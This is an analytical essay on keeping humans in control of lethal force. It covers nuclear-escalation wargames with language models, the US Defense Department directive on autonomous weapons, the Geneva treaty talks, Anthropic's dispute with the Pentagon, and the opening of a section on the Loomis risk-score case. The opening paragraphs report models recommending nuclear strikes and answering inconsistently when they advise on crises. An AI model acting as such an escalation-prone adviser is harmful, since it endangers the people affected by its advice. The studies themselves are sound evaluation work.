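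Part of the gap between 95% and 2% comes from different ways of counting. Payne counted whole games, including any with at least one nuclear strike in up to 40 turns, while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. Counting doesn't explain the whole gap, because at least 268 of the roughly 650 moves in Payne's games (about 40%) were at the nuclear level, including signals and threats. That is well above the overall rate of any model in the benchmark. Payne's models were playing to win against an opponent who kept escalating. They had also read briefings that described some leaders as inclined to take risks, and some players had read that their opportunity might not come again.

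For anyone who might use such models as advisers, the inconsistency Jensen and colleagues found is at least as worrying as the escalation rates. Models gave the same answer in all five runs of an escalation prompt only 43% of the time. On 24% of those prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models recommended nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of that difference may be sensible, since countries have different nuclear doctrines.

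Neither study compared the models with people in the same situations, so neither can show that an AI adviser would be more dangerous than a general. An earlier wargame by Lamparth and colleagues did compare them, and according to Jensen and colleagues' summary, models could be more aggressive than national-security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. However, that game had no nuclear options. The benchmark also gave models no way to ask for more information, which a good adviser would probably do first.

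The experiments are relevant when a staff officer asks a language model to draft options or summarise a crisis. They provide almost no evidence about software that distinguishes a missile plume from sunlight on a cloud, which is a different kind of system and fails differently. Payne writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. Both studies tested general-purpose models, not a military system with its own data, instructions and safeguards.

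### Whether better warning helps the leader

In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Kimball argues that using AI in the earlier steps could leave humans with almost no real choice, even if the pledge is kept. He warns that AI-enabled warfare will leave less time for judgment, that algorithms may write the options commanders receive, and that leaders under stress are prone to automation bias. He calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but insufficient. A president who sees one assessment and three options, all produced by software, can still refuse, but has little basis for doing so.

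The counterargument is that better warning could give a leader more time and fewer false alarms. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, revisit their earlier argument that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings opportunities as well as risks. The opportunity is real, but speed alone offers little. Flight time is fixed, so software can save minutes only on the steps around the decision. If it cut the assessment from three minutes to one, a president facing a submarine attack would have six minutes to decide instead of four. That is a large gain, though the same two minutes would add little in an attack by silo-based missiles.

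Accuracy probably matters more. Better software, or more kinds of sensor, might have recognised the sunlight that fooled the Soviet satellites in 1983. But the false data in the American alarms did not come from the sensors. Officers found the error by checking the raw data, which they could do because the system had not yet merged everything into a single verdict. No country has ever recorded a nuclear missile attack, so developers would have to train the software largely on simulations, and a simulation caused the 1979 alarm.

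The effect of AI on the president's choice depends a good deal on how the warning system is designed. If warning crews keep separate access to the sensors, and enough practice to use it, AI can be one more check on a false alarm. If they see only a fused result with a confidence score, both they and the president lose the means earlier crews used to catch errors. The Lima statement does not favour the first design over the second.

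A change in launch policy could give a leader far more time to decide than any software could. A president who had ruled out launching on warning could wait to see whether any explosions occurred before deciding. Kimball wants nuclear states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation and to discuss automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. In his answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee, Correll opposed even lowering the alert level of silo missiles, arguing that their readiness deters an attack.

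## Two standards for lethal force: appropriate human judgment and meaningful human control

One leader orders a nuclear launch, but in a conventional war many officers order attacks every day. A rule that reserves lethal force for humans therefore has to specify what a person must know and do before each attack. The US Defense Department requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", under which the human role depends on the weapon and its use. Campaigners and many states favour meaningful human control over each attack. The two standards require mostly the same things for weapons that people aim at a chosen target, but they differ for weapons that people release before knowing exactly what the weapons will hit.

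### Directive 3000.09

The American standard of appropriate human judgment comes from the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), an internal directive. The department reissued it as *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). An official quoted by DoD ManTech called the update "a clarification, not a major change", and it left the sentence on human judgment unchanged. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, thought changing that sentence would have been very significant, because its wording had been central to the American position at the United Nations.

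The department classifies a weapon by who selects its targets. A weapon that can select and engage its own targets counts as autonomous even if an operator is watching and can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or a "specific target group", that an operator has selected. A specific target group can be a particular formation of tanks but not a model of tank. The classification depends partly on how people use the weapon, so a homing missile that finds its target after launch can still count as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics make it likely that the missile will detect only the targets they picked.

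Engineers must design both kinds of weapon so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". Operators have separate duties to take appropriate care and follow the law of war, but the department does not prescribe how much judgment anyone must exercise in a given attack. Its glossary does not define "appropriate".

Other provisions are more exact. A weapon must complete its attacks within a time and an area that fit the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must break off or prompt the operator for more input. Operators must have a display they can readily understand and a clear procedure for switching functions off.

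A new autonomous weapon must also pass two senior reviews, one before formal development and one before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both. The under secretary for research joins the first review, and the under secretary for acquisition joins the second. Before development, the reviewers check that the design allows for human judgment "in the envisioned planning and employment processes", so people can exercise that judgment well before the attack. A substantial change to the algorithms or the intended targets requires new approval.

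The directive exempts many weapons from these reviews. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are supervised systems that defend bases, vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attack, provided they fire only at equipment. The exemption also covers systems that use non-lethal means, such as jamming, against equipment. The directive does not apply to mines or cyber weapons. For all other weapons, the deputy secretary can waive the reviews in a case of "urgent military need", and Congress has asked for reports on such waivers. After a waiver, the judgment standard still formally applies, but the reviewing officials do not check whether the weapon meets it.

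Contrary to a common belief, the Defense Department does not prohibit any type of autonomous weapon, as an article in War on the Rocks points out. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic adds that the directive binds only the department, not the police or the CIA, which has played an active part in American drone strikes.

The Pentagon may soon replace the 2023 version. In June 2026 Donald Trump told the armed forces and security agencies to adopt AI faster, according to Weaver's *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (2026). His memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomous weapons, as Yu (2026) reports in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*. The Pentagon had not released a new version by late September, and it appears not to have done so by early December.

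### Meaningful human control

Article 36, a small British organisation that works on weapons law, introduced the rival phrase "meaningful human control" in April 2013 in *Killer Robots: UK Government Policy on Fully Autonomous Weapons*. The British government had promised that its weapons would always be under human control, and Article 36 asked what that control would consist of. It proposed that international law should require meaningful human control over every individual attack. In a briefing for diplomats later that year, it said this meant that the operator must have adequate information about the target and its surroundings, a person must initiate the attack by a positive action, and the people responsible must be accountable for the outcome.

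The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the phrase a more exact meaning in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They derived two conditions from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people control their actions if these come from a mechanism that is their own and responds to reasons. The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. If an ambulance pulls up beside the target and the commander would have held fire, the weapon has to hold fire. The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do, and to accept that others may rightly hold that person responsible for its effects.

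Neither condition requires anyone to watch the attack. An officer who approves each target in a few seconds could fail both conditions, while a machine that acts alone could in principle meet them. The account therefore deals with nominal approval better than a rule that somebody must press a button does. But the account is much harder to apply, because no test can cover every reason a conscientious commander would have for holding fire.

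The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the traditional guardian of the laws of war, prefers limits that a military lawyer can check. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It would allow other autonomous weapons to attack only "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, missiles and warships. That would rule out attacking a civilian bus that carries soldiers in the morning, which is a lawful target only while it does so and may be full of civilians again when the weapon finds it. The ICRC also wants to prohibit the use of weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit, and since 2021 it has called for limits on how long a weapon may operate and over how large an area.

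### One munition, one hour

Suppose a commander releases a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it. It will search a square ten kilometres on each side for an hour and attack any tank of a certain model. The commander has good intelligence that enemy tanks are in the area but has not picked out a particular one.

Under the American directive this munition is autonomous, because a model of tank is a class of targets and not a specific target. It is not used for defense, so it needs both senior reviews. After those reviews, the commander can release it in accordance with the law of war and turn to other work. The human judgment is the choice of area, hour and type of target.

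Under Article 36's standard, the answer depends on what counts as an attack. If the release is the attack, a person has initiated it and knows a fair amount about the area. If each dive is an attack, nobody has looked at the tank that the munition hits in the fiftieth minute, or at whatever is next to it. Information about the area also goes out of date quickly. A vehicle travelling at 40 kilometres an hour crosses the square in 15 minutes, so the traffic could change completely four times within the hour. Anyone who takes "individual attacks" seriously would probably want a person to confirm the target, or a much smaller area and a shorter time.

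Changing the target or the operator's role brings out further differences. The table assumes that each use otherwise complies with the law of war.

| What the munition may attack | US directive | Control over each attack | ICRC's proposed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tank formation that the operator selected | Permitted without senior review | Permitted if the operator knows enough about the surroundings | Largely outside the limits, since a person chose the target |
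| Any tank of one model | Permitted after senior review | Doubtful | Permitted if people can anticipate and limit the effects |
| The same, with an operator who can call off each dive | Permitted after senior review | Depends on the operator's time and information | Permitted on the same condition |
| Any civilian truck that the enemy uses for supplies | Permitted after senior review | Very doubtful | Prohibited |
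| Any armed person | Permitted after senior review | Very doubtful | Prohibited |

The ICRC and the Defense Department disagree most sharply in the last row. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon could attack people without a significant risk of unlawful killing, because some of them may be wounded or trying to surrender. The Defense Department would leave its reviewers and lawyers to assess that risk for each weapon.

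### The objections to each phrase

The United States objects to "control" because a person can have it without exercising any judgment. A 2018 US working paper for the Geneva talks describes an operator who controls every aspect of a weapon but reflexively presses a button to approve each strike it recommends. This is a good example, but it counts against control alone more than against meaningful control, which on most accounts excludes reflexive approval.

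The *War on the Rocks* article objects instead that talk of humans in the loop implies continuous oversight, which even conventional weapons lack, since gunners cannot recall a shell after they fire it. But a shell lands within a minute or two, roughly where the gunners aimed it, while a munition that can search for an hour may strike something that was not there when the commander released it. The article also predicts that autonomous weapons will matter more in the Pacific, where American forces may have to fight without reliable communications, and a duty to confirm every target could make such weapons useless there.

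The Defense Department defines a semi-autonomous weapon partly by whether the operator retains "control" over the selection of targets. Washington accepts the word in that definition, but it resists a duty to keep that kind of control over every weapon.

Campaigners object that "appropriate" can mean whatever the Pentagon wants. Human Rights Watch (2023) acknowledged that the phrase recognises the value of human judgment, but criticised the department for not clearing up the ambiguities in its 2012 policy. The United States had argued in the 2018 paper that no fixed level of judgment suits every weapon and situation. That seems right, since a battery that shoots down rockets and a drone over a city call for different levels of judgment. "Meaningful" is hardly more exact, and its supporters have had to define it through limits on time, area and type of target. The Pentagon already uses limits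 on time and area in its own reviews. Much of the remaining dispute is about whether an international rule or the Pentagon should set the limits.

### The compromise text in Geneva

Diplomats under the CCW tried to combine the two phrases. The November 2024 version of their expert group's running draft would have had states prohibit the use of autonomous weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human control and judgement", according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. This wording included the campaigners' "control" and the Americans' "appropriate" and "judgement", but left out "meaningful".

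By December 2025, the CCW Group of Governmental Experts on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025) had the nouns in the order "judgement and control". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* describes how the chair also moved the phrase from the part on existing humanitarian law to the part on duties specific to autonomous weapons. This made it look more like a new obligation. Campaigners still wanted stronger wording. In March 2026, Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) repeated that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control.

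The draft of July 2026 no longer restricted autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature, which the ICRC regretted. It would still have required states to make the weapons predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, and to follow specific measures on human judgment and control. Human Rights Watch (2026) especially wanted to keep two of these measures: an assurance that only a human can change a weapon's targets and mission, and the ability to deactivate the weapon. It also asked for the word "human" to apply to both "judgment" and "control", presumably so that no state could count control by software as meeting the requirement.

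On 4 September, the last day of the talks, the chair put on record how the group understood its definition of an autonomous weapon. According to a United Nations transcript, the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. It covers a weapon that chooses its own targets from a category, but not one that attacks a particular formation chosen by the attackers. The one-hour munition is therefore an autonomous weapon under the Geneva group's definition for almost the same reason as under the US definition.

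The group adopted its final report by consensus that day, after heavy editing. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) relays an investigation by *The Washington Post*, which cited documents and three people familiar with the closed session. American and Russian diplomats reportedly spent nearly 15 hours on the text and removed a requirement that the weapons be "predictable" and "reliable", a provision on ethical considerations, and a requirement that humans review AI-identified targets before an attack. One of the *Post*'s sources, whom Yu also quotes, called the process "a death of a thousand cuts". Neither government answered the newspaper's questions. Human Rights Watch separately found that the references to traceability, explainability, design and development had been removed.

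For the one-hour munition, the most important loss was the provision on human review. Read literally, it would have required a person to look at each tank before the munition dived, which would have settled the doubtful cases in the campaigners' favour. In the adopted text, states still treat human judgement and control as necessary for compliance with international law, but they do not explicitly require anyone to look at the target.

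The removal of "predictable" and "reliable" is harder to explain, because the Defense Department already requires much the same of its own weapons. They must function as anticipated in realistic conditions, and the department's principles for AI include "reliable" and "traceable". Washington apparently objects less to these qualities than to an international text that might hold it to them. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch told the *Post* that the United States has also favoured voluntary guidelines for cyber and space weapons. The administration may have wanted to keep its options open while its own directive is under revision.

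Governments also disagree about what the remaining words require. Türkiye stated on the final day that the references to control and human judgment set no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law and do not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. Human Rights Watch nonetheless judged the text a sufficient foundation for treaty negotiations in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The November review conference then declined to authorise those negotiations.

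### Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon

Anthropic, an American company, tried to reserve the decision for humans through a contract. US defence and intelligence agencies have used its AI model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes these limits as purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

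In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude could not conduct autonomous lethal warfare reliably enough, given how serious a mistake would be. This objection depends on Claude's unreliability, so it would weaken as the models improved. Amodei also accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

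The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei on 24 February 2026. According to Anthropic's undisputed account, he called the company's concerns "understandable" but said the Pentagon had many other suppliers, who would never hold "any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and the formal designation followed in March.

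The government's case rests on accountability. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Todd Blanche of the Justice Department as writing that military authority belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company". The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* similarly rejects a supplier's "private veto over lawful operations". The argument is serious because voters can remove a president but not a software company. But "lawful" is a weak standard here. Directive 3000.09 bans no type of autonomous weapon, so Anthropic's clause was stricter than the Pentagon's own policy. The clause did not prevent decision support, and the *Post* reported that Claude helped the US military identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran.

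Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two separate laws. On 27 August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, ruled for the company on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against it for its public criticism and denied it due process, and that the designation before her was unlawful. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude posed a security risk under that law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In an April order, reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), the same court had called Anthropic's refusal to authorise the two uses the "impetus" for the designation. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which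 was still open in mid-November, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

Neither court had to decide whether a human must control lethal force. Lin ruled for Anthropic but noted that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI supplier. Such a clause therefore works only while the customer wants the product enough to accept it. If Hegseth was right about the other suppliers, Anthropic's refusal affects which model the Pentagon uses, but the Pentagon can still build the weapon.

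## The autonomous weapons talks in Geneva

The parties to the CCW first agreed to discuss autonomous weapons in November 2013, seven months after Article 36 proposed meaningful human control. Campaigners hoped the talks would lead to a new protocol. The 1980 convention is a short framework with separate protocols on particular weapons, such as landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Each protocol binds only the states that accept it.

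Russia and the United States could therefore allow a protocol on autonomous weapons to be adopted and then decline to join it. But they have opposed one, probably because a rule that most countries accept puts pressure on the rest. India has come closest to admitting this concern. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, its ambassador asked the parties to avoid the "stigmatization of emerging technologies".

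### How one state can block

Consensus means that a decision passes without a vote if no party formally objects. A government that dislikes a text can let it pass by staying silent, but a single objection blocks it. The rule covers the agenda and the list of speakers as well as the final report, so a government that doesn't want to be seen defending autonomous weapons can object to procedure instead.

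These quarrels can take up whole meetings. The parties' annual meeting in November 2025 had a shortened format and lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. Delegations skipped the general debate and went straight to the final report. A year later Russia blocked the opening session of the review conference in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak. Deen (2026), in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, quotes Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, who says the conference never formally adopted its agenda or rules of procedure and worked informally all week.

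The consensus rule also hides how many governments object, because those with similar doubts can keep quiet once Russia has refused. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) gives a partial count. Of the 26 countries that spoke most at the March 2026 session, 13 supported a binding instrument, eight did not, and five had not declared a position.

The argument for consensus is that it keeps the military powers in the talks. Japan values the CCW because its 128 parties include the "major players", and South Korea and India made much the same point in September. An agreement that Russia, China and the United States all accepted would cover far more of the world's autonomous weapons than one they ignored. The drawback is that each of them can weaken the text during negotiations and still refuse to accept it.

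### Five mandates

Diplomats and experts met informally in 2014, 2015 and 2016. The parties then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, open to all of them, which has met every year since. In 2019 the parties adopted 11 guiding principles. These affirm that the laws of war apply fully to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for decisions to use them, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. The principles do not prohibit any weapon or specify what a person must do before an attack, which is largely why all the parties could agree to them.

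Each later step depended on the wording of the group's mandate.

| Year | What the parties asked for |
|---|---|
| 2013 | An informal meeting to discuss questions about the technology |
| 2016 | An expert group to build on the informal meetings |
| 2021 | "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" |
| 2023 | "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" |
| 2026 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

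The verb agreed in 2026, "elaborate", is no advance, because it was already in the 2021 wording, which the United Nations (2022) restated in a paper for the group. The progress is in replacing "measures", which could have been almost anything, with "an instrument", a single text that states could adopt. The instrument can still be a treaty or a declaration, and the 2023 mandate added the phrase "without prejudging its nature" to keep both possibilities open. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, called the mandate "a carefully crafted formula" in a speech published as the Netherlands' Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament's *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. The states that drafted the mandate did not let civil society follow the discussion, as Reaching Critical Will complained at the time.

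The group had 30 days of formal meetings over three years to carry out that mandate. States risked being "overtaken by technological developments" if they waited, in den Bosch told Reuters (2026) in March. The group agreed on a consensus report on 4 September, after the American and Russian deletions. The United States praised the definition of an autonomous weapon, which it said had "long eluded us". Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute to a text that had taken three years to write. By September the parties agreed fairly well on what they might regulate, but much less on how to regulate it.

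### The votes in New York

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so no state can block a resolution there. Since 2023 Austria has led a yearly resolution on autonomous weapons, which goes first to the First Committee, where all members discuss disarmament. The committee approved the 2023 resolution by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, and the full Assembly then adopted it by 152 to 4. The 2024 resolution passed by 161 to 3 in the committee, with 13 abstentions, and by 166 to 3 in the Assembly. The 2025 resolution passed by 156 to 5 in the committee, with 8 abstentions, and by 164 to 6 in the Assembly. In October 2026, 163 states supported the resolution in the committee, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

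Russia voted against the resolution in each of the first three years. India opposed it in 2023 and abstained in 2024. The United States supported it twice and then voted against it in 2025, when it also turned against the broader resolution on military AI. Opponents have objected mainly to discussing the subject outside the expert group in Geneva. According to the United Nations record, one of them told the First Committee in 2023 that the draft was meant to undermine the group, which it called the "only and best forum" for the subject. In September 2026 Russia, which has no veto in the General Assembly, repeated that discussion elsewhere would be counterproductive.

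These majorities overstate the support for a treaty. The early resolutions asked only for reports and consultations, so the United States could vote for them while opposing a binding rule. Fewer states support more specific proposals. Automated Decision Research counts 130 states that have at some point favoured a binding instrument, but only 76 had backed negotiations on the basis of the Geneva text by September 2026, 70 of them parties to the CCW. During the review conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, JURIST reports.

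In July 2023 António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called for a treaty by 2026 that would ban autonomous weapons that operate without human control or oversight and cannot comply with the laws of war, and regulate the rest. He and the president of the ICRC made a joint appeal that October and renewed it in August 2026, but he had no power to make governments meet the deadline. *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028* (Mills, 2026) lists the missed deadline among the results of the November conference. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to decide whether to set another.

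### What the main governments want

Russia argues that existing law fully covers autonomous weapons, and told the September meeting that it saw no convincing argument for "preventive" restrictions. It also expects the weapons to reduce harm in war. It accepts that human control helps to ensure compliance with the law, but wants each state to choose the form of that control. Russia could then affirm human control while remaining the only judge of whether it was keeping its word. It wanted the expert group to "remain a forum for discussions".

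The United States proposed a five-year process towards a non-binding text. It argues that existing law suffices, that the technology is changing fast, and that experts need more time to work out how the law applies to these weapons and when a modified system needs a new review. In September it suggested subgroups on technical and legal questions, more annual sessions, and voluntary exchanges about national practice. The first and third arguments are in some tension, because if specialists still need years to establish what the law requires, a commander in the field can hardly be sure of it now. The United States could answer that clarifying a law is different from adding to it, and that a treaty drafted too early would make the wrong details binding.

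China supports the "continuous development of rules" within the CCW and a mandate acceptable to everyone. Its idea of a ban is narrow, although its position sounds friendlier to a treaty than the Russian or American one. A 2022 Chinese working paper described unacceptable autonomous weapons by five characteristics, including that nobody can intervene at any point during the task and that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started. A munition with a working off switch would not fit that description, and few armies would want a weapon they could not switch off, so the ban would restrict China very little.

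India wants the experts to keep deliberating and to compare how governments apply the principles they have already agreed on. It argues that countries "inhabit different security realities" and that rules should not impede legitimate research or civilian uses. Israel stressed in September that the expert group's report leaves open what kind of instrument, if any, will follow. It did not explain its position further at that meeting. Mills lists Israel with Russia and the United States among the opponents of a binding treaty.

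Britain, France and Germany all praise the CCW but differ on its next mandate. Britain wants one with "broad support" that draws on military and technical expertise, and in September it asked for neither a treaty nor negotiations. Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) submitted a paper on behalf of 44 states, including France and Germany, in favour of negotiating from the expert group's text. In September France said that the next mandate could be for negotiations, but that it would work with others on a mandate everyone could accept. It also listed what the experts had left unfinished, including limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters. Germany regretted some omissions from the group's report but called it an excellent result, given "the many ways this process could have been derailed". France and Germany both seem to prefer a weaker text that includes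 the military powers to a stronger one without them.

A bloc of Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the campaign for a binding protocol. Their main argument is that governments wrote the laws of war for human decisions, and that without common rules each country will interpret them differently. Austria warned of "a myriad of national approaches". Brazil objected that the September report no longer included the existing prohibition on weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate or limit. Norway wanted a binding instrument but would accept guidelines alongside it, and Switzerland was open to a similar mixture. None of these states thought another round of discussion worthwhile. Panama proposed cutting the group's meetings to five days a year if the parties only renewed its mandate, and the ICRC's delegate said repeatedly, in different words, that the old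 mandate was over.

### What the parties agreed in November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November and ended on Saturday the 21st, a day late, after overnight talks. The parties gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but did not use the word "negotiate". According to Rauf, they dropped the words "prohibitions and restrictions" because Russia insisted. JURIST reports that the group will recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, and that the parties will choose between them only after drafting is complete.

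So no state has agreed to prohibit anything or to be bound by what the group writes. Any party can object to the draft, and can object again when the parties choose its legal form. This mandate could lead to a treaty in 2028, a declaration, or no agreement.

None of the main camps got what it had asked for. Russia had wanted a forum for discussion, but the group now has to produce a text. The United States had wanted five years and a promise that the text would be non-binding, but it got two years and no such promise. The states that want a treaty got neither a negotiating mandate nor any mention of prohibitions. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the compromise a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. The compromise can be defended as a significant step forward from the 2023 mandate, but it looks much less impressive given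 the 2026 deadline.

Leaving the legal form until last may weaken the text. A government that might end up bound by a sentence will bargain over it as though it were already law, so the diplomats could spend two years negotiating wording as cautious as a treaty's for what turns out to be a non-binding declaration. But if the form had not been left open, there would probably have been no mandate at all. Leaving it open could also help, because Washington may accept firmer wording if it expects the text to be voluntary, and other states could later turn that wording into law.

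### Declarations and summits

Meanwhile, governments have tried to agree on military AI without a treaty. The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and revised it that November. Nearly 60 states have endorsed it, but Russia and China have not. The endorsing states promise to use military AI in accordance with international law, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, test systems for clearly defined tasks, train people to resist automation bias, and keep the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration resembles the Pentagon's directive, and neither bans any weapons.

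The February version also included a request that states keep human control over actions critical to "informing and executing" nuclear decisions. The revised version left out this request, which covered the only specific decision the declaration had reserved for humans. The United States still kept the same commitment in its national policy.

The second effort is a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a general call to action at The Hague in 2023. In Seoul in 2024, 61 countries endorsed a more detailed blueprint with the wider nuclear wording, but China declined to endorse it. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the outcome. Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine endorsed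 it, but the United States and China did not.

If governments refused reservations mainly because they would be legally binding, more of them should have endorsed the voluntary texts. The fall from 61 endorsements to 35 suggests that some governments also object to the content, or to being seen to accept limits while their rivals do not. However, American policy changed between the second and third summits, and other governments may have followed Washington's lead. Still, the fall gives some reason to doubt that governments would easily agree on a non-binding instrument in Geneva. They do have a growing number of places to seek agreement. Vestner and Cleobury (2026) point out in *AI in the Military Domain* that UN discussions have recently added another forum on military AI.

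### A treaty without the main users

States that want a binding rule can try to get around the consensus rule without leaving the CCW. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) recommends using Article 8 of the convention. Any party can propose a new protocol to the secretary-general, who asks the other parties for their views. If a majority agrees, at least 65 of the 128, he has to convene a conference open to all states, and Russia and the United States could not prevent it from meeting.

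The 70 parties that backed negotiations are just enough, but the proposal would fall short if six withdrew their support. They backed earlier versions of the text, before the cuts of 4 September, and most were referring to negotiations that everyone would join. Under Article 8, a conference also adopts new protocols "in the same manner as this Convention", which states adopted by consensus. A majority can open the conference, but Russia could attend and argue that it still has a veto over the result.

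Leaving the CCW would remove that problem. A group of willing states could write its own treaty, as others did for landmines and cluster munitions, or the General Assembly could call a conference that decides by vote. Negotiators could then restore what was taken out in Geneva and add a ban on weapons that target people, which Stop Killer Robots wants but the expert group never agreed to. The campaign cares more about starting negotiations than about which route states choose, and argues that one year of negotiations would be enough.

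In September, Singapore called a binding instrument the "gold standard" but objected that one without the states that develop and operate these weapons would "hardly be considered effective". Russia, the United States and Israel would almost certainly stay out, and China and India probably would too. Some supporters might also hesitate. South Africa, which wants a negotiating mandate, warned that moving the talks out of the CCW would deepen divisions. France and Germany have committed only to negotiations within the CCW.

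The objection seems right for the next few years, since such a treaty would not stop attacks by countries outside it. But members could refuse to make, buy or export the prohibited weapons and their parts, and allies of the United States that joined would have to settle which weapons they could use alongside American forces. These effects would matter more if industrial countries such as Germany joined, but those countries are the most reluctant to leave Geneva. These limits are not a reason for other countries to wait until the main users of the weapons agree, because waiting would let the main users decide when, or whether, there is a treaty.

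Rauf expects the choice to depend on whether the work of 2027 and 2028 produces anything meaningful and, if it does not, whether the majority has the political will to move the talks out of the CCW. The possibility of a move already gives the majority some influence. Russia and the United States both want the subject to stay in the CCW, where each has a veto, so they have a reason to concede something there if they believe the others might leave.

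## State v. Loomis: risk scores as advice to the sentencing judge

Unlike the parties in Geneva, a state supreme court can make a binding rule without anyone else's agreement. The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) is the best-known American ruling on algorithms in sentencing. The court let judges use risk scores within limits, though it could have barred them from sentencing altogether.

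### The sentence

Prosecutors in La Crosse County believed that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, and charged him with five offences. Loomis said he had driven the car only after the shooting. He pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors dropped the other three, but under the plea agreement the judge could still take them into account.

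The judge, Scott Horne, ordered a background report, which came with scores from the COMPAS program. Loomis scored high on all three of its risk scales. The report included a warning against using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. The prosecutor still cited the scores as factors in the sentence. Horne told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community. He ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk tools, and imposed six years in prison followed by five under supervision.

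Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, arguing that the use of COMPAS had denied him due process, the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure. Horne refused, saying the sentence "would have been exactly the same" if the report had never mentioned COMPAS.

### What COMPAS produces

Northpointe designed COMPAS to help corrections departments place offenders, manage them and plan their treatment. The software draws on the offender's criminal file and an interview. According to *Machine Bias*, an investigation by the American newsroom ProPublica, its scores derive from 137 questions. The software lists needs such as housing or drug treatment, and gives separate scores from 1 to 10 for the risk of pretrial, general and violent reoffending. Scores up to 4 count as low, 5 to 7 as medium, and 8 to 10 as high.

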